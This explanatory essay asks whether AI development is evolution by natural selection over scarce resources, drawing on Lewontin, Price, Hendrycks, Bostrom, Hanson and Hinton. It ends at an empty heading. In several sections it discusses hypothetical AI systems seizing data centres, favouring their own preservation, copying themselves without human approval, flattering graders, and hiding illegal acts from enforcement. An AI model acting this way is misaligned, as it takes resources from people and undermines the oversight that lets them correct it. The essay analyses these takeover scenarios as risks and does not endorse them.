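# Whether advanced AI can be developed without an evolutionary struggle for scarce resources, and what that means for human survival

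## What would make AI development an evolutionary struggle for scarce resources?

Natural selection is the process by which variants that pass on their traits more successfully become more common in a population. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed it in 1858 to explain how living things change and why they suit their surroundings so well. Some researchers have recently applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that AI systems will multiply, differ from one another and compete for computing power, energy and money, some of which humans also need to live, and that the systems that take the most for themselves will win.

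In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Hendrycks (2023) argues from two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and it tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning that agents pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. Either premise could be false while the other is true. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry* that their opponent Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat and disputes only how close it is.

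A struggle for scarce resources requires both selection and a resource that is in short supply. Much of the argument depends on distinguishing these two conditions, which people often conflate.

### When selection happens

The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory of natural selection to three conditions. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary.

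1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, workings or behaviour.
2. Differences in reproduction: the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates. A variant's fitness is how many successors it leaves.
3. Heredity: fitness runs in families, so that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too.

Lewontin wrote that the population will change while all three conditions hold. None of them mentions genes or cells, and he pointed out that the inheritance could be cultural. He also described an experiment by Spiegelman and colleagues on molecules of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a mixture of raw materials and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, including one that resisted a substance that slows copying. With the substance present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1, while without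 it both doubled every minute. So selection acted on bare molecules, and the mutant had an advantage only when the substance was present.

Programs can also meet the conditions, since developers can copy software exactly or with changes, and some versions run on far more machines than others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes this claim about technologies in general and AI in particular. Hendrycks imagines firms adapting AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to different jobs and placing them under different restrictions. In his scenario, firms with weaker designs copy stronger ones, and the agents that do well get more work.

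Natural selection might act on programs even though people make them and they do not reproduce. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated population in which nothing has parents. The surroundings produce units of two types, A and B, and regular extinctions wipe out every unit. Type A alters its surroundings so that they later produce more of type A. Type A came to dominate even when type B was initially produced at twice the rate. The simulation concerns chemistry before life and shows only that selection without reproduction is a coherent idea. Still, a chatbot whose popularity leads its maker to build more like it is in a rather similar position to type A.

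Heredity is the weaker point, because an AI system that designs its own successors might produce descendants with little in common with it after a single generation (Harris 2026, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*). Even when a population has both differences in reproduction and resemblance between parents and offspring, it can fail to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, following the philosopher Samir Okasha, explains that this happens when the parents with many offspring are not the ones whose offspring resemble them. In a counterexample from Godfrey-Smith, a population evolves even though its two variants leave the same average number of offspring, because one reproduces twice as fast. Such a case would not be unusual for software, whose generations could be very short. Lewontin's three conditions are therefore a good first test,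 but they are neither sufficient nor necessary for evolution.

### The Price equation

George Price, who came to evolutionary theory from chemistry and computing, found a way to separate selection from everything else that changes a population. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, states it in words roughly as follows: the change in the average value of a trait equals the covariance between fitness and the trait, plus the average difference between parents and their offspring, weighted by the parents' fitness. In symbols,

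$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the trait value of parent $i$, $\bar{z}$ is the population average, and $w_i$ is the parent's relative fitness, scaled so that the average is 1. $\Delta z_i$ is the offspring's trait value minus the parent's, and E is the average. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term, transmission, covers any change in the trait from parent to offspring.

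Suppose the trait is how often an AI agent checks with a human before it acts. Half the agents check 80% of the time and half check 40% of the time, so the average is 60%. Customers find checking tedious, so the agents that check more leave 8 successors for every 12 that the others leave. The relative fitnesses are 0.8 and 1.2, the selection term is −4 percentage points, and the average falls to 56% in one generation. Now suppose developers retrain every successor to check 4 percentage points more often than its parent. The transmission term is +4 percentage points, which offsets the selection term and keeps the average at 60%. Selection is still acting, but an observer couldn't detect it from the average alone.

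Engineering can offset selection, as long as it is strong enough and somebody keeps doing it. Harris's point about self-designed successors also concerns the transmission term. Radical redesign makes that term large and could push a trait in either direction.

The equation does not predict anything by itself. Gardner says it follows from definitions, and some critics have compared it to the footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the opponents. He answers that a general definition of selection is worth having because it shows which features are essential to selection and which only tend to accompany it. Scarcity often accompanies selection but is not essential to it.

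### Selection without scarcity

Lewontin argued that natural selection does not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria that divide at different speeds undergo selection even when they have more broth than they can use. Gardner draws the same conclusion from the Price equation, which has no term for resource competition. Such competition can seem central to natural selection because Darwin developed the idea by drawing on Malthus, who wrote about populations outgrowing their food.

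A lineage of AI systems is a group that inherits its behaviour from a common source, such as one model family. Suppose two lineages start equal in number, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 9%. Now suppose instead that the total can never grow, but the shares shift at the same rate.

| Years | Slower lineage's share | Its size if the total grows | Its size if the total is fixed |
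|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | about 29% | about 5,500 | about 0.57 |
| 500 | about 1% | about 5 billion billion | about 0.02 |

The slower lineage's share after $t$ years is $1.09^t / (1.09^t + 1.10^t)$ in both worlds, so the selection term is also the same, and the lineage loses about 0.23 percentage points in the first year. With growing resources, it becomes a tiny minority but still gains members every year, whereas with a fixed total it shrinks to about a fiftieth of its original size.

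If humans were the slower lineage, the first world might be tolerable, but the second could be fatal. The growth in the third column must also stop well before the 500 years are up, because no supply of energy or chips grows by a factor of five billion billion. Once it stops, the fourth column applies.

Papale and colleagues ran their simulations with both unlimited and limited resources. Type A came to dominate in both, but the limit changed how long it took. These results support only limited conclusions, because the simulated units could not take resources from each other. Where a resource is scarce, an agent can gain by taking it from a rival, and traits that make agents good at taking can start to correlate with fitness.

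### What AI systems could compete for, and at which level

A resource is scarce here if one party's use leaves less for others. Computing power is scarce because a chip that runs one model for an hour cannot also give that full hour to another. Harris defines the fitness of an AI program as the computing power that humans allocate to its descendants, so in his model this resource and reproductive success are the same thing. Energy, chips and the capital that pays for both are scarce in the same way. Users are scarce because their time and money are limited. Data is different because two models can learn from the same text without using it up, so it becomes scarce only when an owner keeps it from others.

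Selection over these resources could act at three levels.

**Variants in training.** Model versions become rivals when a developer trains several and keeps only one or a few. Most of the improvement within a version, however, comes from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in the direction that improves its score. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that gradient descent and natural selection share one mathematical form. As a population of variants narrows towards a single point, the variance and covariance within it become small, and the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness to the trait becomes the gradient that gradient descent follows. Frank calls the law, at that stage, a notational partition of change. A single model adjusted by gradient descent has no rivals, despite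 the shared mathematical form.

**Products and companies.** Customers choose among models, investors choose among firms, and firms copy what sells. Hendrycks attributes most of the pressure to this competition and to competition between militaries. Schoenmakers, Reydon and Kirschning (2024), in *Evolution at the Origins of Life?*, review a standing objection to evolutionary accounts of business, which is that a set of firms is a collection of similar things, whereas reproduction and common descent tie a biological population together. The objection seems strong against companies but has less force against the models they sell, because models in a family often descend from a common source by copying and modification.

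**Systems that copy themselves.** An AI system might start new copies of itself and obtain machines to run them on, without any human deciding whether the copies should exist. This comes closest to biological evolution, and human preferences would then matter only to the extent that they affected the copying.

Selection at different levels can work in opposite directions. Lewontin's example is a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles inside the cell outmultiply the normal ones, but a cell with only abnormal particles dies. Selection among particles favours the abnormal ones, while selection among organisms works against them. Gardner notes that there is no reason in advance to expect one level to prevail. Similarly, a model variant that flatters its graders could get through training and then either lose its customers or keep them.

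### How helping can evolve

Helping is common in biology, and it can spread in well-understood ways even though the helper loses something by it. This makes the argument harder to settle than it would be if selection rewarded only taking.

Kin selection is one. Price showed that the selection term equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance, so a trait increases when the slope is positive. Gardner then splits the slope in two. The helper's own trait changes its fitness by $-c$, the cost. Its partner's helping changes its fitness by $b$, the benefit, and counts to the extent $r$ that partners share the trait. Helping spreads when

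$$rb > c$$

which is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. If helping costs one successor and brings the partner three, $r$ has to exceed one third. The quantity $r$ is a statistical association and can even be negative, when partners resemble each other less than chance would have it. For AI the implication is a little uncomfortable. Copies of one model that mostly deal with each other have an $r$ close to 1, so the rule allows a great deal of mutual help among them. It gives them no reason to help people, who carry no copy of the trait.

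Reciprocity can sustain help between unrelated parties. Suppose two parties meet repeatedly, each can give the other $b$ by giving up $c$, and each meeting has a chance $p of being followed by another. Each helps as long as the other does. A cheat collects $b$ once and then nothing, while a steady helper collects $b - c$ every time, for an average total of $(b-c)/(1-p)$. Helping is the better policy if $pb > c$. This requires that the parties are likely enough to meet again, remember who did what, and each have something to offer, so a party that has nothing the other wants gets no help this way.

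Enforcement can make helping the better choice with any partner. It does so when others detect and punish cheating often enough that the expected penalty exceeds $c$, the amount cheating saves. Its main weakness is detection. Hendrycks describes agents instructed to avoid being caught breaking the law, or to risk being caught only when the fines are smaller than the profits. He expects them generally to outperform agents that never break the law. Enforcement would then select partly for obedience and partly for skill at hiding violations.

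### What "without the struggle" could mean

A proposal to develop AI without an evolutionary struggle might have any of three aims.

AI development could aim to avoid selection entirely, which would require breaking at least one of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks describes an optimistic scenario, which he considers highly improbable, in which one trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it at a reasonable price. The laboratory then dominates the field so thoroughly that its researchers' intentions shape nearly every AI agent, leaving hardly any variation for selection to act on.

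Or selection could continue under human direction, with people deciding which systems get copied, as farmers decide which livestock to breed. Müller and colleagues distinguish such "breeder" settings from open "ecosystems", a distinction Rana and Singh (2026) discuss in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. Harris's model assumes this kind of human control because people currently decide which programs get computing power. That control does not guarantee that people will select the traits they intend to.

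The remaining possibility is that AI systems still compete, but helpful ones win. Kinship, repeated interactions or penalties would have to make helpful systems leave more successors than those that take resources for themselves. The helpful systems would also have to help humans, not only other AI systems.

Those who fear the struggle think human survival depends on which of these is achievable, because people live on energy, land and capital that more capable rivals could take. On Hendrycks's account, unchecked selection would favour the rivals with the least reason not to take them. He also expects less altruistic agents to outcompete altruistic ones. If he is right, building some safe systems would not be enough.

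## Does competition for resources decide which kinds of agents survive?

The worry that Hendrycks applies to AI is older than the current AI industry. Its original texts are mostly about uploaded minds, interstellar colonists and early farmers, but they share a line of reasoning that goes roughly like this:

1. Agents differ in how much of what they own they spend on growth, meaning on gaining more resources and making more agents like themselves.
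2. Agents that spend more on growth grow faster.
3. Their successors inherit the habit.
4. Growth eventually reaches a limit, after which one agent's gain is another's loss.
5. Nobody outside the competition has the power to overrule it.

Given enough time, agents that put all their resources into growth end up with nearly everything, even if no agent is malicious. This argument applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to a single trait and adds scarcity and the lack of an overseer.

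### What efficient minds might give up

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways competition could destroy what people care about while producing ever more complex and capable beings.

In one scenario, some people "upload" themselves: a scan captures their brain in enough detail to run it as software, and they make many copies. Researchers then learn to separate mental abilities into modules and connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so uploads begin to hire abilities instead of owning them. They buy arithmetic when their accounts are due, pay a language module to phrase their thoughts, and let an executive module manage their assets and personal decisions. Uploads who still do all this themselves are less efficient and lose ground to their rivals. The economy may end up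 full of structures far more intricate than anything today, none of them conscious. Bostrom doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans as such, but he thinks it would be a catastrophe if nobody were left to benefit from the wealth.

In the other scenario, the workers may stay conscious but lose everything that makes life enjoyable. Humour, love, games, art and friendship take time. People are drawn to them because this helped their ancestors to reproduce, but Bostrom questions whether we can be confident that it will keep helping. The fittest worker of the future might do nothing but repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they are conscious and still have interests like humour and love.

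Bostrom argues against assuming that evolution will continue in a good direction just because it has produced minds and culture so far. That record could be luck. Even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent observers evolved, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success. He says we have no strong reason to assume or deny that competition favours mindless or joyless agents. He also allows that modules might work well only when fitted closely to each other, in which case the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. He concludes that if evolution's default course does lead to such agents, avoiding it requires controlling evolution, which he thinks only a singleton (a world order with one decision-making power at the top) could do.

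Both scenarios depend on the valued thing costing something. If consciousness comes free with intelligence, selection would not remove it.

Like the slower lineage in the earlier table, eudaemonic agents could lose by dwindling away or by surviving with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Bostrom considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because the winners would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives.

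### Colonists at the frontier

The economist Hanson (1998) states the argument mathematically in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He imagines "seeds" that travel between stars. Each seed that lands founds a colony, which grows for a while and then launches its own seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, so whoever arrives first gets them. He also assumes that the colonists' values differ or can change, that each colony chooses its own strategy, and that the process has already run for a very long time.

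The expected number of a colony's seeds that survive the trip to the next star is

$$G = \frac{R}{C \cdot A}$$

where $R$ is what the colony can spend on seeds at launch, $C$ is the cost of one seed, and $A$ is the number that must set out for one to survive. Suppose $G$ were 2 at the very front of the expansion. A lineage there could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still more than replace itself. It would pull ahead, so the old front would no longer be the front. This continues until $G$ falls to 1. At a stable front, then, enormous growth at each star goes along with enormous losses between stars, and the colonists who remain there are the ones travelling at the highest average speed they can sustain.

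Hanson assumes that a colony sets aside a fixed amount for a launching facility and puts everything left over into seeds. Selection then determines the seeds' speed, timing and toughness. The model therefore doesn't prove that selection makes colonists spend all they have on expansion, though people sometimes read it that way. That claim does follow fairly naturally, because a colony that kept half of $R$ for its own enjoyment would halve $G$, and would have to wait longer or travel more slowly to replace itself.

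The pressure is also uneven. The programmer Wei Dai objected that it would apply only at the borders between regions and might leave their interiors fairly untouched. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that somebody would have to work out a model. His own paper predicts large regions of unused resources behind the colonization front, because few colonists stay there. *Space races*, a later paper on rapid settlement of the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they make short hops, and that selection has much less time to change settlers who cross great distances in a single hop, since they go through few generations.

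Hanson later put more emphasis on whether anyone is in charge. Hanson (2003) wrote to a mailing list that without unified control over the universe, nobody can take over evolution in the long run, and only the preferences that produce the most progeny last. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that the character of future colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

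### Outcomes that nobody chose

Competition can also change agents without killing them. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) uses Moloch, an ancient god who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for systems that everyone inside them hates and nobody can stop. Alexander imagines rats on an island with plenty of food, who make art in their spare time. They multiply until food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out.

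Alexander finds the same pattern in a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay his workers more. If he does, cheaper rivals will ruin him, so his firm survives only if he sacrifices that value and matches their wages. Each competitor that gives something up gains a temporary edge until the others follow, which leaves them all in about the same relative position but worse off. Alexander allows that weaker competition, such as that between scientific journals, causes persistent waste without forcing anyone down to subsistence.

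In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Carlsmith criticizes Alexander's essay for merging two different problems. One is the arms race, in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement could help everyone. The harder problem is that some goals might themselves give an agent a competitive advantage. Carlsmith starts with a case where goals give no advantage. An agent that wants happiness and an agent that wants paperclips can gather and defend resources in exactly the same way, and differ only in what they finally do with them. Carlsmith then adds "locusts", agents that want only to consume and expand. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which the other two agents would not do because they want to use that galaxy for happiness or paperclips.

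This distinction weakens the general argument quite a bit. An agent that loves art can postpone art, save all its resources and expand as hard as its rivals. Competition would then select for patience, which is compatible with many values. The argument is stronger where waiting isn't enough, either because wasteful expansion is faster or because the valued thing, such as rest or reflection, has to happen during the expansion.

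In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Competition that someone sets up on purpose, such as a market or an election, doesn't make a future evolutionary. He thinks a world government, strong coordination or strong defences might prevent an evolutionary future.

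Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from a given area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over land. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called this "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

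Agriculture is probably the best evidence that competition can spread a way of life that leaves individuals worse off, although Assadi claims only that this reading of the evidence is plausible. Agriculture is weaker evidence about survival, because many foragers could adopt the winning way of life by switching to farming, and humans competing with much more capable software might have no similar option.

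### Hinton's two chatbots

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, briefly applied the argument to AI in June 2024. In BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he observed that developers already build a kind of self-preservation into chatbots so that they keep working when a data centre has problems. If one of two chatbots is slightly more self-interested than the other, he said, it will "grab more data centers" because it knows they would make it smarter. The chatbots then compete, the most competitive one wins, and humans are left behind. Gardels, the editor of *Noema Magazine*, reports similar reasoning from Hinton's Romanes Lecture at Oxford.

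Hinton's example leaves out some steps. A chatbot that gains data centres has grown, but it hasn't left any successors. Selection in the biological sense begins when the extra computing power goes to new systems that inherit its self-interest. Hinton also doesn't explain how a chatbot gets hold of a data centre that somebody else owns.

By 2026 Hinton was putting more of the blame on companies. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his remarks at a conference in New York. Hinton argued that human nature came out of competition between warring bands of chimps, which favoured chimps that were loyal to their own band and nasty to others. He argued that companies racing to build the smartest possible AI would similarly produce beings that "aren't nice" towards us. In this version of the argument, the companies supply the resources, so chatbots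 don't have to seize them.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that AI researchers are creating interactive fiction trained to predict the language of real beings, not creating beings themselves. He may be right about consciousness, but the evolutionary argument does not depend on it, since the RNA molecules in Spiegelman's experiment underwent selection without experiencing anything.

Hinton treats the outcome as uncertain. In August 2026 he said that nobody really has a clue what AI will be like in ten years, and he has put the chance of AI eventually wiping out humanity at 10% to 20% (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). In an NDTV interview later that year, *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, he called for heavy spending on research into whether we can create AIs that will always like us more than they like themselves, so he presumably does not think competition must overwhelm any design.

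### If resources grow faster than competitors

For two centuries the world economy has grown faster than the world's population, so average income has risen. If that continued, one party could grow without making another worse off.

Bostrom attributes the rise to two limits on human population growth. Most people don't want as many children as they could have, and a couple can have only about one child a year, who then takes about 15 years to mature. A copy of an upload or an AI needs no childhood, so he thinks a population of them could double in days or less. Each copy needs a chip to run on, though, so the hardware limits how many there can be. Free copying would push each copy's income down towards the cost of running it, which is roughly what Malthus expected for human labourers.

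Expanding into space only delays this. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at the speed of light occupies a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time $t$, so its resources grow at a rate of $3/t$. After 100 years that is 3% a year, and after 1,000 years it is 0.3%. By then, a population that still grows at 1% a year is growing faster than its resources. Assadi adds that if there is any limit to the wealth people can extract from a fixed stock of resources, growth in income per person must eventually stop, and population growth might then return people to subsistence.

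These replies show that abundance would end if nobody restricts copying, but not how soon. A few centuries of abundance could give people time to set rules, but a fast-copying population might use up the resources much sooner.

### If cooperative groups win

A cell that copies itself at the body's expense can take over the body and kill it. Alexander gives cancer as an example and says the immune system holds it back. Perhaps societies of agents that suppress infighting would likewise beat societies that don't, and cooperative values would spread with them. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to his essay, similarly objects that Alexander seems to assume everyone is 100% selfish, and that niceness could win if people were only 95% selfish.

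Bostrom gives this objection some support. Advanced agents, unlike plants and animals, might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and let others verify the commitment. Coalitions at war over resources would bid for allies, so some eudaemonic agents could strike a good bargain with the eventual winners and be safe from then on.

But alliances can also compete with each other. An alliance that spends part of its wealth on leisure or art produces less than a rival that doesn't, so Bostrom expects it to fall behind in the long run. Its members might foresee this and cut that spending early. The competition stops only when an alliance has no outside rivals left.

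Cooperation inside a group is also little guide to how the group treats outsiders, as Hinton's chimps illustrate. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) is a talk about how human values might survive among many competing AIs. One commenter took parts of it to suggest that competition might favour affection, friendship, play and curiosity even after AI reaches human ability. The commenter disagreed, partly because an AI that gets more chips can run more copies of itself to go after more resources. Copies that share one aim would hardly need friendship to cooperate. So the success of cooperation refutes the claim that only selfish individuals win, but it doesn't show that humans would belong to the winning group.

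### If someone starts far ahead

An agent with a thousand times the resources of its rival might seem safe from a small difference in growth. Suppose the leader grows by 9% a year and the rival by 10%. The rival draws level after

$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(1.10/1.09)} \approx 756 \text{ years}$$

If growth rates stay constant, a lead only delays being overtaken. A million-to-one lead lasts only twice as long as a thousandfold one, because the time depends on the logarithm of the lead. If these growth rates are weekly, the thousandfold lead disappears in less than 15 years.

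Growth rates may not be constant, however. In Hinton's example, more data centres make a chatbot smarter, which helps it to get still more. Suppose an agent's growth rate is $ax$, where $x$ is its size and $a$ measures how well it turns size into growth. The agent that starts with the larger $ax$ grows faster, and the gap in growth rates keeps widening. A rival a thousandth of its size would need an $a$ more than a thousand times as large to overtake it. A newcomer only slightly more self-interested than the incumbent would therefore lose. This feedback is what makes Hinton's example alarming, but it also undermines the claim that the most competitive trait wins.

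Good defences could protect a lead too. A reader of Carlsmith's talk guessed that defenders have about an 80% chance of having the advantage in space, and that leaving locusts unchecked would therefore lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. This is one person's estimate, and defences would not stop locusts from taking resources that nobody owns yet.

The main reply is that a leader can change from within. Even if error-correcting codes make copying nearly perfect, as Bostrom expects, learning, new abilities and unexpected combinations of modules could still produce agents with different aims, and those that care most about growth would spread inside the leader's territory. Assadi is more hopeful, since highly capable AI systems might preserve their goals through error correction, and people might reset any system that drifted. If that works, an early lead could settle which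 values last, though it would protect humans only if the leader's values included concern for them.

### What rich societies keep

If competition eliminated everything that doesn't help with growth or reproduction, many common policies and institutions should already have disappeared. Wealthy countries pay for orchestras and make contraception easy to get. Many of them restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks hurts their economies. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage.

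A peacock's tail is useful because only a healthy bird can grow one, and art or humour could likewise help agents survive by advertising abilities that are hard to fake. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve such activities. Much display in nature exists to attract mates, which software doesn't need. Auditors might inspect a mind directly, just as lenders now rely more on bank statements than on designer suits. And the displays that survive might be worthless in themselves, like the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth.

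His broader reply is that human preferences haven't adapted to modern conditions. If people wanted as many offspring as possible, they would be queuing to donate to sperm and egg banks. If technology and society stayed as they are, he expects humans would evolve a direct desire for offspring or a strong dislike of birth control. He cites the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control and whose women had nine children on average.

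The Hutterites also show that a group's growth depends on whether children keep their parents' way of life. Nine children per woman means about 4.5 daughters, so the group multiplies by 4.5 each generation if every child survives and stays. If more than about 78% of the children leave, the group shrinks. Human children can abandon their parents' way of life, whereas an exact copy of a program starts out with all of the original's dispositions.

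Assadi argues that recent experience makes us underestimate how much competition matters in the long run. People today live far above subsistence and can make choices that would have ruined their ancestors. Technology has also changed so quickly that the practices best suited to one period have not had time to spread before the next. If change slows, selection may have time to spread the best-suited practices.

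AI could weaken that protection even while technology keeps changing quickly. The effect of selection depends more on how many generations pass than on how many years, and software could go through a great many generations before the next technology arrives.

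## Is AI development already evolution by natural selection?

AI development almost has to count as evolution by natural selection under Lewontin's three conditions, and hardly anyone who has written on the subject denies this. A field of maize also meets these conditions, so meeting them does not by itself make something dangerous. Writers disagree about what kind of selection AI systems undergo and how much of it humans control.

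### Hendrycks's argument

For variation, Hendrycks expects many different AI agents instead of one dominant system, partly because variety is useful. Several models that pool their answers usually beat a single model. For heredity, which he calls retention, he requires only that each version resemble the one just before it. Developers easily meet this condition when they copy a model and adjust it. They also meet it when they train a model from scratch, because they reuse the data, designs and training environments that worked last time.

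His example of fitness in software is the web browser. Microsoft's monopoly gave Internet Explorer a large advantage, and for a while people needed it to open certain websites. Users left anyway as it became slow and insecure. Microsoft's next browser, Edge, runs on the same technology as its rival Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a competitor's product without anything that looks like reproduction.

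The argument so far shows only that selection happens. Hendrycks also needs it to be strong enough to override what developers want, and for this he relies on competition. When an AI agent works for months without a mistake, its owner is tempted to stop checking it, since checking costs money. Owners then give agents vaguer goals, along with bank accounts, authority over other agents and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse fall behind those that accept. His historical evidence is the shift from Deep Blue to language models, in which developers gave up transparency for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules its makers could inspect, while the makers of language models often discover what the models can do only after release.

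That history shows that people will accept a system they don't understand if it works better. They might not accept one that disobeys them, because a buyer would consider it worse at its job.

Hendrycks then argues that selection favours selfishness. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information, often at the expense of others, whatever its motives. Lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals, which by one estimate accounts for a quarter of cub deaths, but they do not intend to spread their genes. He expects AI systems that are useful, or merely look useful, to spread because the people who train and buy them reward whatever they believe to be right. A system that is part of its owner's daily operations is more likely to be running next year than one that is easy to switch off. A system that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, so it gets used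 more widely.

This definition is broad. An AI that takes over someone's job can count as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also applies the word to an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that humans understand less well. A spreadsheet that put bookkeepers out of work would presumably qualify too. So part of Hendrycks's conclusion that the most influential AI agents will be selfish is true almost by definition. The frightening part, that these agents will deceive people or take power from them, needs separate support.

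### Why evolved cooperation might leave humans out

Evolution also produced vampire bats that feed hungry members of their group, and people who help strangers. Hendrycks thinks the mechanisms usually used to explain such behaviour either would not apply between AI systems and humans or would work against humans.

Reciprocity would end once humans had little left to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and he thinks much more capable AIs would have about as little reason to cooperate with people. Kin selection would not protect humans either, since they are more closely related to cows than to any AI. He reverses Hamilton's rule here, saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must exceed relatedness, but the conclusion still holds. Selection between groups would not help, because a group of AIs gains nothing by including members who slow it down.

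Hendrycks argues that three things must all be true for clever agents to work out that harming people is wrong and behave accordingly: reason can discover which moral claims are true, the true ones are good for humans, and an AI that knows them will act on them. Someone who gave each of these a 70% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of all three at about 34%. Hendrycks spends longest on the second condition. An AI that set out to maximise pleasure might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and that replacing them with digital minds would produce more pleasure.

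All this concerns AIs that choose freely whom to help. It hardly touches the period in which humans still decide which systems get copied.

### Cowen's request for a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks, to whom he attributes a probability of doom above 80%, offers verbal arguments where biologists and economists would build a formal model. He wanted such a model to include two things. First, at least in the early days, humans will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and most people don't look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. Second, humans can offer AIs contracts that tie reward to results. If AIs are indifferent to risk, such contracts might get the best possible work out of them. If they dislike risk, they will shirk too much, and if they shirk completely, people may stop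 investing in them, which would also be a form of selection.

A very small model is enough to locate the disagreement. Suppose a selfish habit, such as telling customers what they want to hear, wins an AI system a fraction $g$ of extra business when nobody notices it. With probability $q$ people do notice, and then the system loses a fraction $L$ of its business. The habit spreads if

$$g(1-q) > qL$$

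If the habit gains 2% when hidden and loses 50% when exposed, it spreads only when people catch it less than about 4% of the time. Cowen's optimism makes sense if $q$ is well above 4% while humans do the choosing. Hendrycks expects AIs to come to know more than the people who judge them, which would lower $q$. Neither measures $q$. The penalty $L$ also lasts only as long as humans control the money, and Cowen limits his claim to the early stages for much the same reason. Harris's model is a fuller attempt at what Cowen asked for.

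### How Darwinian is it?

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this. They use a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. Some populations are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution. Others are marginal, such as empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, or most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't vary.

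Here is roughly where AI development falls on the dimensions that matter most for the argument.

| Dimension | Paradigm case in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random errors and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes |
| Size of steps | Mostly small | Sometimes complete redesigns |
| Lines of descent | One or two parents | Tangled, because firms borrow from each other |
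| Causes of success | The individual's own features | The model's features, but also its maker's money and reach |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks never says where the variation will come from. Natural selection depends on copying that is very accurate but not perfect. Cells leave at most about one error for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy. A human cell has about six billion letters, so it makes fewer than one error per division on average. Engineers can check a copied program against the original and remove any errors. Variation in AI therefore has to come mainly from changes that people make on purpose or set programs to make.

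They give most weight to intelligent direction. Engineers try changes they expect to work, and people then choose which results to keep. That choice matters more in their view, because even random variation can produce what people want if people select from the results.

Some of the other dimensions are less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich make them sound. They say that natural selection has less influence when improvements pass freely between lineages, which happens a lot in AI, especially where companies publish their models. But bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance in just this way, by taking genes from quite different bacteria, and resistant infections are dangerous even if this kind of evolution is only marginally Darwinian. The biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, thinks AI could do something similar. A language model might predict what abilities it needs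 to survive and copy itself, then find code that supplies them. The safety of AI depends on who or what does the selecting, not on whether lineages mix or change in big leaps, though both make it harder to apply lessons from biology to AI.

### The comparison with domestic animals

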